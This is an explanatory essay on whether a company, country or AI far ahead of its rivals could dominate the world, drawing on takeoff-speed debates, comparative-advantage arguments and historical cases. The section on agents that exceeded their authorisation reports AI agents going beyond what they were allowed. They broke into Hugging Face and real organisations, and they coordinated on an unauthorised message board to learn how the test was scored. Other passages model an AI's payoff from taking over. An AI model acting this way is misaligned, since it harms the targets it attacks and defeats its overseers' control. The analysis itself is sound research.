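The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks that AI slightly worse than the truly transformative kind will come first and will already be very valuable, so many companies will be using it by the time anything better appears. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The world economy now takes decades to double, so even a slow takeoff by his definition would bring the fastest growth in history.

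Gradual change can still be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only a little higher than the one a millimetre away. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them.

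Many people took Christiano's view to mean that no single project could get a decisive advantage, because rivals would always be close behind. In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed. Christiano had compared the future to the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and Kokotajlo accepted this and argued as follows:

1. Since the Industrial Revolution began, a lead of about 30 years has been enough to defeat the rest of the world. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860.
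2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 years and about 4 months should be enough.
3. Technology projects often have leads of that length.
4. Leaks and spying will not speed up nearly as much as research, so a project could keep its lead for several years.

He put the chance that a single project would be able to take over the world at 30% or more, even in Christiano's future.

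Christiano objected that a project that kept everything to itself would fall behind. It would need chips, energy, data and other people's software, and could get them only by trading. In a booming economy, companies that sold their inventions could soon outspend one that didn't. He thought it much more plausible that a major country could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily.

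Kokotajlo later decided that his own argument had a more basic flaw. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" is short for decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead, by the number of ideas that only the leader has and by the time a rival would need to catch up. The difference is easiest to see with invented numbers:

- At first the world produces 100 useful ideas a year, and the leader has 300 that nobody else has. Its lead is three years.
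- A lead of 30 years, which would allow it to dominate, is worth 3,000 ideas.
- Progress then becomes ten times faster, so the world produces 1,000 ideas a year. A lead of 3,000 ideas is now worth only three years, as Kokotajlo had said.
- But the leader's 300 secret ideas are now worth less than four months. To keep its three-year lead, it has to increase its hoard to 3,000.

If the leader could keep only a tenth of the world's new ideas to itself, its lead would grow by 100 ideas a year, and it would need 27 years to get far ahead, even if rivals rediscovered none of those ideas.

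Kokotajlo compared the projects to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they speed up, the distance between them grows, but the second car remains three seconds behind. The formula describes this situation, with a constant L and a falling T. If a strong wind behind both cars provides 90% of the acceleration, the distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks a lot. The wind represents research that everybody can use, so the more such research there is, the less one can treat L as a constant.

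He concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he still thought a decisive advantage was possible. He thought that having 30% of the relevant research inside one company at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. He also pointed out that a small organisation could gain control of a large one without defeating it in a fight. For example, a company could gain control of its own government through lobbying and activism, using AI to make both more effective.

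His correction implies that the share of progress a leader keeps private matters at least as much as the speed of takeoff. A slow takeoff in which companies stop publishing could carry a greater risk of one actor getting far ahead than a somewhat faster one in which they sell everything they make.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also become dominant without attacking or threatening anyone, just by growing faster than all others. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), also by Tom Davidson, examines how this could happen.

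When two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their economies never changes. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more workers, which produce more output. Its growth rate may then rise with its size. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. Under this equation, a country that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Take two blocs with outputs of 60 and 40, and set k so that they start by growing at 6% and 4% a year. After 10 years their outputs are 150 and about 67, and after 16 years they are 1,500 and about 111. The larger bloc's share of the total has risen from 60% to 93%. After less than 17 years, the equation makes its output infinite, so it can describe only a period before physical limits take over. Most economists don't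 expect AI to speed up growth significantly in the first place.

If all other countries traded freely with one another, a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow them by itself. The United States produces about a quarter, so the others would form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could pass half, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable change would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

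No country makes everything it needs, but Davidson doesn't think this is a serious obstacle. Even if cutting off trade temporarily reduced everyone's output to a third, the leader's share would still be more than half. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

He takes diffusion much more seriously, because copying a technology is easier than inventing it. He notes that when OpenAI announced o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Companies that sell robots and chips also give buyers a chance to take them apart. A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to forbid its companies to make profitable sales, which would make the country poorer in the short run.

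Geography makes it harder for one country to get far ahead. If American AI becomes very good at design, it will be most useful where there are factories and workers to build what it designs, and most of those are outside the United States. If it instructs German workers in how to build robots in a German factory, the robots stay in Germany and can build the next generation there. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely version is a US-led alliance that outgrows authoritarian countries by extending today's export controls on AI chips.

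A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought this underestimated how quickly secrecy could improve. Once AI systems do all the research, no person needs to know the secrets, so rivals can't bribe anyone or plant a human spy. Even a small country might then outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, unless others attacked it or cut off its trade. This argument is strongest for leaks by people. But an AI system is also a file, and a thief who copies it gets most of the leader's progress at once, while a defecting engineer takes only what he knows.

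Expansion into space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead could stay dominant after others had matched its technology.

Davidson considers it less likely, though not absurd, that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The world's productive buildings and machines are worth about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion worth and doubled it every month would overtake everyone else in nine months (2⁹ = 512). If doubling took a year, as he estimated for the period just after AI reaches human level, the company would need almost nine years. It would have to keep its monopoly on the best AI throughout and persuade its government not to interfere.

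### How far apart are today's developers?

Recent leads have been short. Amodei had a reason to stress how close his rivals were, because that made Anthropic's delay look like a greater sacrifice, but independent figures are similar to his. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

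If capability doubles every four months, a seven-month lead makes the leader's AI 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, times as capable as the follower's. That is a large commercial advantage, but it's hard to see how it would let anyone dominate a country with nuclear weapons. If progress were twice as fast and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be squared, to about 11. With a doubling time of one month, it would be 128, and the follower would have to cut its lag to less than two months to keep the ratio at 3.4.

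These lags are short partly because much of the progress has been public. Researchers move between companies, rivals study each other's products, and some developers publish their models for anyone to download. This shared progress helps every developer, which Kokotajlo compares to a strong wind behind every car. Past lags are therefore a poor guide to a future in which the leaders publish less and their own AI does most of the research.

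The figures also compare only released models, and developers can use a model internally before outsiders can test it. The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra is one example. If a leader used its models for three months before releasing them while a follower released its own at once, a measured lag of seven months would correspond to a true lag of ten, and the ratio would be 5.7 instead of 3.4. The error shrinks if the follower also holds models back, and the measured lag could be too long if the follower holds them back longer than the leader does.

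## Would an actor far ahead of the rest use its power against them?

For one actor's lead to end in catastrophe through its rule, four things have to be true:

1. The actor can dominate everyone else.
2. It chooses to try.
3. It succeeds.
4. Its rule is catastrophic for the people under it.

An actor can dominate others only if it has a large lead in something decisive. In Forethought's view, a country would probably have to stop its technology from spreading to get such a lead. A country that did this seems more likely to use its lead against others than one that got ahead by luck, though it may only have wanted to feel safe.

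An actor far ahead of the rest would choose to dominate them only if it wanted something that domination would bring and expected to get more of it that way than by trading with them or leaving them alone.

A leader can only estimate its own strength before it acts. It has to believe that its rivals cannot hide, strike back or catch up, and it may be wrong. A failed attempt can also be catastrophic. Vinge imagined two states with military superintelligence programmes, each convinced that whoever finishes first wins for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology until the final hours, when both take enormous risks. He thought that might be "a real extinction event", even though neither side would have achieved dominance.

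The last step depends on how the actor rules. Bostrom warned against assuming that a singleton would have the habits of large human bureaucracies, such as micromanaging and expanding their own powers, though some singletons might.

### "Total Tech Wars"

In 2008, a heated exchange took place over the choice to dominate. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts and the comments on them. Hanson opened "Total Tech Wars" by quoting two remarks. Yudkowsky had said that a state with a one-day lead in uploads could publish its methods and let everyone join in, but only if it trusted every partner not to hold back a better trick. Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, thought that a state with a lead and a loyal population of uploads could disarm the world's dictatorships. Shulman pointed out that ordinary people could stay rich in a world of uploads only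 if the uploads were obedient, and that obedient uploads could also conquer the world for their owner.

Hanson replied that any new technology can be described as a conflict, because some people gain more from it than others and a few lose, and that any conflict can be described as a total war. People who believe they are in a total war will tolerate little dissent at home, but they may not fight for years, since the best strategy may be to grow quietly and turn their wealth into weapons only at the end. Peaceful behaviour therefore can't reassure a rival who already believes in the war, which helps explain how the belief can be self-fulfilling.

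Hanson thought brain emulation was the largest technological disruption he could foresee, but he saw no special link between it and total war. He saw it as a big change that some people could win by a wide margin, and thought anyone who considered it different from other big changes had to explain why. In modern societies, he wrote, most conflicts take place within systems of peace and property, and winners rarely hurt others much by spending what they have won. He wanted brain emulation companies to seek profits and let themselves depend on one another, as they would if each expected the others to do the same.

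He applied the same reasoning to new kinds of minds. People who saw the coming of these minds as a war between them and everyone else might try to delay their arrival, or to make them slaves unable to fight.

In the comments, Yudkowsky objected that "total tech war" was an inflammatory phrase. He called such scenarios "winner take all" and said they need not involve fighting. Hanson answered that if everything is at stake, "winner take all" is total war, and it makes no difference to the losers whether the winner shoots them or lets them starve. Yudkowsky also asked whether an unfriendly AI with a decisive lead would take over the world instead of trading with it. Hanson agreed that it would fight if "unfriendly" meant an AI that saw itself in a total war, but complained that Yudkowsky had not defined the word.

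### "Singletons Rule OK"

Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer the next day in *Singletons Rule OK*. He defined a technology as winner-take-all if, other things being equal, one actor tends to end up with the option of becoming a singleton. A technology can fit this definition even if the actor never becomes a singleton, or becomes one without shooting people or taking what they own.

He thought it was easy to predict what an AI indifferent to people would choose. He assigned a payoff of 10 to sharing technology and trading, and 1,000 to taking over the universe. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would choose to take over, unless it had already signed a binding treaty.

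These payoffs are based on the attempt succeeding. If failure would leave the AI with nothing, trying is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 1%, because 1% of 1,000 is 10, the payoff from not trying. If failure would be as bad as success is good, the chance has to be above 50.5%. A government facing rivals with nuclear weapons is closer to the second case. An AI that expects its makers to replace it anyway is closer to the first, because it has little to lose.

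Yudkowsky also held that other possible minds, given the same option, would not kill people, starve them or tell them how to live. One commenter said that any absolute power terrified him, citing Lord Acton's dictum that power tends to corrupt. Yudkowsky replied that Acton was writing about humans, and that an AI would not pick up human weaknesses by itself. He granted that it is hard to build such an AI and to trust the people who set it up. On his view, then, much of the danger comes earlier, when people with ordinary weaknesses decide what the AI will want.

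Yudkowsky also asked Hanson what he would do if he came to believe in sudden, large jumps in one actor's power. Hanson said that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight for himself or for those who most shared his values. Yudkowsky thought the natural response was to look for a way to avoid the war. Hanson later said that, given Yudkowsky's assumptions, he might well join his coalition.

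They also disagreed about Yudkowsky's plans. Hanson thought that announcing an AI project meant to take over the world sounded like a declaration of war on everyone else. Yudkowsky objected that he had not stabbed anyone and that he cooperated with the world whenever he went to the supermarket. Hanson answered that a man who steps on an ant may not think of it as war, but he could be badly hurt if he has underestimated the ant. If AIs cannot easily take over, projects that say they will could start serious and needless conflicts.

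Hanson's point about the ant can be put into numbers. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt to dominate succeeds, *r* the chance that the resulting rule is catastrophic, and *w* the chance that a failed attempt leads to a catastrophic war. The chance of catastrophe is then

s × r + (1 − s) × w

Suppose a well-meaning project has a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, there is a 10% chance that its rule is catastrophic (*r*). If it fails, there is a 40% chance of a catastrophic war (*w*). The total chance of catastrophe is 0.05 + 0.20 = 25%, and four-fifths of it comes from failure. Good intentions lower *r*, but they do little to lower *w* if nobody else believes in them.

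Hanson and Yudkowsky still agreed on a good deal, and neither thought that overwhelming power must end in disaster. Two weeks earlier, Yudkowsky had complained that Hanson seemed to equate a dominant mind with an unfriendly one, and Hanson had apologised and reworded his post. Hanson also accepted that people might want a singleton if they could choose what kind, though he feared the war it might take to create one. In "Stuck In Throat", he considered a world in which an AI could suddenly take over and nobody could prevent every attempt to build one. He agreed that the only reasonable strategy there would be to build the first such AI oneself and make sure of its goals. He doubted that we live in such a world, mainly because he didn't believe an AI could grow so fast.

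### Does trade protect the weak?

Many people expect a powerful AI to trade with humanity because of comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In 2024, Yudkowsky illustrated the principle in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

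| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| **Freedonia** | 6 | 4 |
| **Sylvania** | 10 | 10 |

On its own, Freedonia needs 26 hours to make 30 buns and 30 hot dogs, and Sylvania needs 50. In the time each takes to make 15 buns, Freedonia could make about 7 hot dogs and Sylvania could make 10. Freedonia gives up fewer hot dogs per bun, so it should make more of the buns. If it sends Sylvania 30 buns in return for 15 hot dogs, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs in 25 hours, and Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours. Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five.

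The example assumes that both countries go on existing whether or not they trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a 2024 reply to Yudkowsky, argues that Ricardo's model also assumes self-ownership. A country trades only if trading is better than being left alone, so it must have the option of being left alone. If England's dictator conquered Portugal, he would still want each country to make what it makes most efficiently, but whether the Portuguese gained or suffered would depend on him.

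Seizure can be added to the example. Let G be what the stronger country gains from trade, V the value of what it could seize, and C the expected cost of seizing it, including the risk of failure. If the country cares only about its own gain, it refrains only if G is greater than V − C, or

G + C > V

Freedonia gains one hour from trade. Suppose Sylvania's land would save it six hours over the same period, and taking and guarding the land would use up the equivalent of four. Freedonia invades, because it gives up five hours (1 + 4) to save six. If Sylvania could raise the four hours to six, Freedonia would give up seven by invading, so it would go on trading. In that case, peace would depend mostly on Sylvania's ability to fight back, although people credit it to trade.

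A growing lead probably makes all of this worse for the weaker side. Better weapons reduce C, and better technology raises V because the leader can do more with the same land. G can shrink almost to nothing. If Freedonia became a hundred times as productive at making both goods, the same exchange would save it only 36 seconds. Dealing with much slower partners also has drawbacks. One reader of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* compared such dealings to letting a toddler cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients, and asked at what price anyone should accept.

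Even a leader that respects property might not pay people enough to live on. *Plentiful, High Paying Jobs in the Age of AI*, by the economics blogger Noah Smith, points out that everyone always has a comparative advantage at something. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* (2026) adds that computing power is scarce, so machines will have to specialise and leave some work to people. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* accepts the principle but argues that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not what anyone earns. If a machine can do an hour of someone's work for a penny's worth of electricity, employers have little reason to pay that person more than a penny for that hour.

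Barnett (2025), who also co-wrote the Mechanize essay, warned of this outcome in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Barnett used a standard model in which AI workers are perfect substitutes for human ones. If a third of income goes to the owners of capital, such as machines and buildings, wages in this model vary with the cube root of capital per worker. A thousandfold increase in workers, with no new capital, would then cut wages to a tenth of their former level. Wages would recover if capital also grew a thousandfold, but that could take a long time.

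The obvious precedent is the horse, whose numbers in Europe have fallen by about 90% since 1890. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gave three reasons to expect people to do better:

- Engines were about equally superior to horses at every task, whereas AI is much further ahead of people at some tasks than at others, so each can specialise.
- People can use new technology to produce more, but a horse can't drive a tractor.
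- People will own the AIs, and will spend some of the income on things that other people make.

He thought the worst case would be fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence, which would replace workers without making the world much richer.

His last reason matters most here because it depends on people keeping control of the machines and their profits. That condition fails if the actor far ahead is an AI, or a government that owns all the best AIs and ignores everyone else's property. The debate about wages is mostly about a world in which the leader has already chosen not to seize anything.

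In 2008, Hanson expected future beings to enforce at least some property rights, for instance in land or sunlight, to keep the peace among themselves. Unproductive humans could survive on even a tiny share of such a rich world's income. Yudkowsky feared that the AIs would agree to exclude people. Hanson's argument also depends on several powerful parties having reason to keep the peace with one another, and an actor far ahead of the rest has much less reason to do so.

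### Would a superintelligence want what people have?

The condition G + C > V also holds if V is zero, meaning that people have nothing the leader wants. In the 1998 symposium, the physicist Michael Nielsen suggested that this might be the case. He defined a "Dominant AI" as one that seizes control of every area people care about controlling, and thought it far from certain that a superintelligence would be one. He gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. A more extreme example was bacteria, which share the planet with humans and have as good a claim as we do to being its dominant species. In what he called a "Limited AI" scenario, superintelligent machines would occupy a niche that people do not use and so have little reason to dominate us.

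Vinge found coexistence plausible. He thought superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster, and people might mistake them for a force of nature. But second- and third-rate superhumans, he wrote, might still be stuck in our part of the universe. People would be safe only if every capable machine, not just the most capable one, had moved away or was harmless.

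The usual reply to Nielsen is that resources are useful for almost any goal. A machine whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips can both do more with extra energy, matter and computers. Either could therefore take what people need to live, even without any hostility toward them.

Yudkowsky argued that even if the solar system is so big that a superintelligence could easily leave the earth alone, it would do so only if it wanted to. Suppose it surrounds the sun with a shell of solar collectors. Leaving a hole that lets sunlight through to the earth would reduce its energy by about one part in 2.2 billion. Bernard Arnault, then worth $170 billion, would lose the same share of his wealth by giving away $77.18, but that doesn't mean he will send it to any particular stranger.

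By the same arithmetic, an AI that valued humanity's survival at one billionth of everything else it could get would leave the hole. But Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to give a machine even that much concern for people. An AI at an earlier stage, with all its factories on Earth, would also have to give up a much larger share of its resources to spare people, who might still be able to switch it off or build a rival.

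Nielsen's example of Feynman suggests that a machine might be brilliant but unambitious. Yudkowsky replied that nobody has offered an easygoing person the universe, so we can't conclude that such a person would turn it down. He also argued that if a company's AI wandered off into the woods with a solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want machines that solve hard problems, and training for hard problems rewards persistence. Even a lazy AI might find it easiest to reach its goal by building a more energetic AI.

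These arguments support persistence better than they support unlimited ambition. Yudkowsky's own example is the chess program Stockfish, which contests every pawn without having feelings. But Stockfish never tries to get a faster computer, because it compares only positions on a chessboard. The danger comes from an equally persistent machine whose choices range over the whole world. AI agents that use computers and networks already have a much wider range of choices than a chess program.

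### AI agents that exceeded their authorisation

Yudkowsky gave an early example from 2024, when OpenAI was testing whether its model o1 could break into a piece of software. A fault in the test kept the software from starting, but the model found another fault, used it to start the software and got the answer.

Much larger incidents followed in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive, as far as METR could tell, was to find out how the test's scoring worked.

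Anthropic's models also broke into real organisations during tests that its staff had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reported on trials by Britain's AI Security Institute. In a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

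The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence here that a narrow goal can make forbidden actions useful. Information about their score was reason enough for the agents to break in, even without a desire for power over the company. The attack also shows that large numbers of agents can cooperate in ways their developer never authorised, so a group of fairly ordinary systems might act together like one powerful actor.

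None of this shows that the agents were hostile to people or wanted power for its own sake. Their developers had asked them to hack something, so the hacking is weak evidence of what they would do in other work. In the wrongly configured tests, the models may have taken real systems for part of the exercise. METR had to infer the agents' motives from their behaviour and written reasoning, and that reasoning may leave out what drove them. The British percentages count only completed attacks, so they reflect skill as well as willingness. GPT-5.6 Sol may have tried just as often and failed.

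None of these agents had a realistic chance to dominate the world either, so nobody has observed what such a system would do with one. Yudkowsky's caution about easygoing people applies in both directions. We can't conclude that an agent would decline to rule when it has never had the option, or that it would accept just because it broke a rule to improve its test score. Simulations would give better evidence if agents could gain far more control than their task required and could not tell the simulation from real work.

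## What have those with unmatched power done with it?

No AI system has yet had a realistic chance to dominate the world, but people have often had overwhelming power over other people. The most discussed modern case is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from the first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949. During those four years, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union, its main rival, or force it to give up its atomic programme.

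### The American nuclear monopoly

How much restraint this took depends on what the United States could have done. The size of its arsenal was a closely guarded secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control. He said that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The government published the early figures only in 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. The table released by the Department of Energy (1993) gives these totals:

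| Year | Weapons | Combined explosive power (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

Each weapon in the 1945 stockpile was about as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher totals, from 6 in 1945 to 235 in 1949, but the declassified figures come from the department responsible for building the weapons.

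In June 1946, the United States offered to give up its monopoly on atomic bombs under a plan that the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mining onwards. It would inspect all countries, and none could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would dispose of its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and governments to work out the controls afterwards. At the end of 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

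Each proposal required the other side to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, Soviet leaders would have had to open their country to inspectors while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb, which it was. Historians still disagree about how sincerely either government negotiated.

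Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly before it ended. In 1946, General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. John von Neumann, the mathematician who spoke of an approaching singularity, reportedly said that if others wanted to bomb the Soviet Union tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

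The most public calls for war came after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, proposed starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. President Truman's government disowned the idea, and the air force suspended a general who boasted that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week.

### Why the United States held back

The simplest explanation is that the United States had too few bombs. In 1947, officials told Truman that none was assembled and ready for use. The air force had only about thirty bombers that could carry an atomic bomb, and they could reach most Soviet cities only from bases overseas. In May 1949, a committee of officers assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities, although the stockpile had been 50 the year before. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial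 capacity by 30 to 40%. But it did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

This explanation can account only for the decisions of the few officials who knew the size of the stockpile. Russell and most members of Congress did not know it. The explanation also became weaker every year as the stockpile grew.

Even with more bombs, the United States would have suffered heavy losses in a war with the Soviet Union. American forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, while the Soviet Union kept a large army in central Europe. In *Unrest Assured*, the political scientist Nuno Monteiro does not count the United States of 1945 to 1949 as a sole superpower, because Soviet strength on land balanced American power.

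Few voters wanted another war, and in January 1946 thousands of American soldiers overseas demonstrated to be sent home. Truman also had moral objections to using the atomic bomb. After the bombing of Nagasaki he halted further atomic attacks, telling his cabinet that killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1948 he told advisers that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. But he had let the first two attacks go ahead, and in November 1950 he said publicly that his government was considering using the bomb in Korea.

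The American government also misjudged how much time it had. Its intelligence agencies thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, so anyone who wanted to attack before then had reason to wait for a larger American stockpile. The Soviet test came four years earlier than the agencies expected.

All these explanations apply to the years of the monopoly, so that period alone cannot show which mattered most. The years just afterwards are more informative. By 1952 the United States had 841 nuclear weapons, almost five times as many as in 1949, while the Soviet Union probably had a few dozen and no good way to deliver them to American cities. American superiority may have been greater after the monopoly than during it.

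President Eisenhower did consider using it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, quotes a 1953 letter in which Eisenhower feared that paying for deterrence indefinitely would drive the country to war or dictatorship. He wondered whether duty to future generations required the United States to start a war "at the most propitious moment". He never started one, and by early 1955 his government had formally rejected preventive war. A shortage of bombs cannot explain that decision. Expected losses, public opinion and moral objections may each have contributed, but nobody can measure how much.

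Anders Sandberg's 1998 claim that nuclear weapons were not a dominant technology holds for 1945 to 1949. The bombs could not have stopped the Soviet army, and American spies knew too little about the Soviet atomic programme for an attack to destroy it reliably. His further claim that the United States could not control the weapons' development worldwide is less certain for the early 1950s, because the country never tried to do so by force.

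If Sandberg is right, the American monopoly is poor evidence that a government with a decisive strategic advantage would hold back, since the United States never had such an advantage over the Soviet Union. It did have complete power over Japan after Japan surrendered in 1945. American officials drafted Japan's new constitution, brought in food and carried out a land reform that let tenant farmers buy their fields. Japan regained its independence in 1952. The United States also served its own interests, since it wanted an ally against the Soviet Union and kept its military bases. But it imposed its will on a people who could not resist, and no catastrophe followed.

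### The Chatham Islands and the Congo

In 1835, about 1,700 Moriori lived on the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. They were of Polynesian descent and had been isolated for centuries. Their law forbade killing, so men who fought a duel had to stop as soon as one drew blood. In November and December, a ship brought about 900 Māori from two groups, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, armed with guns, clubs and axes. Earlier wars had driven them from their own land, and sailors had told them that the islands had plenty of food and inhabitants who did not fight.

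The Moriori at first looked after newcomers who were weak from the voyage. When the newcomers began to claim the land, Moriori men met to discuss what to do. They outnumbered the invaders, and some of the younger men wanted to fight, but the elders insisted on keeping the law against killing. The men decided to offer peace and a share of the islands' resources. The invaders attacked before hearing the offer, killed about 300 people and enslaved the rest. By 1862, only 101 of the Moriori alive in 1835 were left. Their descendants still live on the islands and in New Zealand.

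In 1885, the European powers and the United States recognised King Leopold II of Belgium as ruler of the Congo Free State, after he promised free trade and a campaign against slave traders. The state belonged to him personally, not to Belgium. In the 1890s, as demand for rubber tyres grew, the state claimed the wild rubber over a vast area and gave villages quotas to collect. Leopold's soldiers took women hostage until the men delivered enough rubber, and burned villages that resisted. Officers demanded a severed hand for each cartridge used, as proof that soldiers were not wasting ammunition on hunting. Some soldiers cut hands off living people to make up the number.

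Nobody knows how many people died, because there was no proper census until the 1920s. Estimates of the fall in population range from about one million to more than ten million, and disease, hunger and a low birth rate account for much of it. Edmund Morel, who worked for a shipping company, noticed that ships arrived in Belgium full of rubber and ivory but went back with mostly soldiers, guns and ammunition. He realised that nobody was paying the Congolese for what they produced. He helped start an international campaign, and in 1908 Belgium took the Congo from its king.

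| | What the stronger side wanted | How the weaker side could hit back | Who could restrain the stronger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Soviet Union, 1945–49** | Security from a rival | By invading Western Europe | American voters, Congress and allies |
| **Japan, 1945–52** | A harmless country and later an ally | Hardly at all | American voters, Congress and allies |
| **Chatham Islands, 1835** | Land and food | By fighting, which its law forbade | Nobody |
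| **Congo, 1885–1908** | Rubber and ivory | By local revolts | Almost nobody, until foreigners campaigned |

The ability to hit back helped protect the Soviet Union, but Japan was not doomed without it. The stronger side's aims mattered more for Japan. The United States gained most if Japan prospered and stayed friendly, whereas the invaders of the Chatham Islands wanted the Moriori's land. Leopold needed the Congolese alive to collect rubber, yet huge numbers died. Being useful to a stronger power is therefore little protection if that power can force people to work and replace those who die.

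Leopold ruled two countries at the same time. Belgium was prosperous, and its parliament and constitution limited his power. In the Congo he answered to nobody, so his character alone cannot explain the difference between the two. He was also a minor figure among European rulers, which shows that an actor needs only local superiority to cause a local catastrophe.

Elections are not a complete safeguard either, because they protect outsiders only if voters care what happens to them. In 1838, the American army forced the Cherokee off their land in the south-eastern United States, and thousands died. The government wanted the land, and so did many of its voters.

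These few cases can't show how often unmatched power leads to disaster, especially because the Chatham Islands and the Congo are well known precisely because they ended so badly. But they are enough to refute the claim that it always leads to disaster and the claim that civilised rulers can be trusted with such power.

### A single superpower after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left the United States with no equal. In 1999, the political scientist William Wohlforth argued that such a "unipolar" world would be durable and peaceful. Great powers had often fought over which of them should lead, but no other country could now hope to win that contest. The United States could also calm disputes between lesser powers so that they did not need to arm against one another. Weaker states would usually find it easier to side with the superpower than to oppose it.

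Monteiro agreed that there would be no war between great powers when only one existed, but he expected plenty of other wars. By his count of 46 war years since 1776, the United States was at war for 13 of the 22 years after 1989, or 59% of the time, compared with about 15% of the time before.

He thought the kind of war would depend on the superpower's strategy. If it defended the existing order or tried to change that order in its own favour, it would end up fighting smaller countries that could not deter it. If it withdrew, other countries would fight one another. He also thought that a small country in conflict with the only superpower is in an unusually bad position, because no rival great power exists to protect it.

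Wohlforth (2012), in *Review of Unrest Assured*, answered that the period was the most peaceful since the modern system of states took shape in the seventeenth century, judging by the number of wars, the number of people killed and the chance that any given state would be at war. He called Monteiro's measures a convoluted way to say "Iraq and Afghanistan". By his account, fighting insurgents in those two countries produced well over 90% of the casualties and costs of all American wars since 1990. But he conceded that his earlier theory was incomplete. It explained peace among the major powers only if one also assumed that the United States would choose to provide security in important regions, and it did not cover wars involving smaller states.

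Both sets of figures can be right. Monteiro counts the years in which the strongest country was fighting, while Wohlforth counts violence in the whole world. A superpower could fight many small wars and still prevent a few enormous ones. But neither man can show that American dominance caused what he describes, because other things, including nuclear weapons, may have kept the major powers at peace. Monteiro himself thought the period was too short to test his theory.

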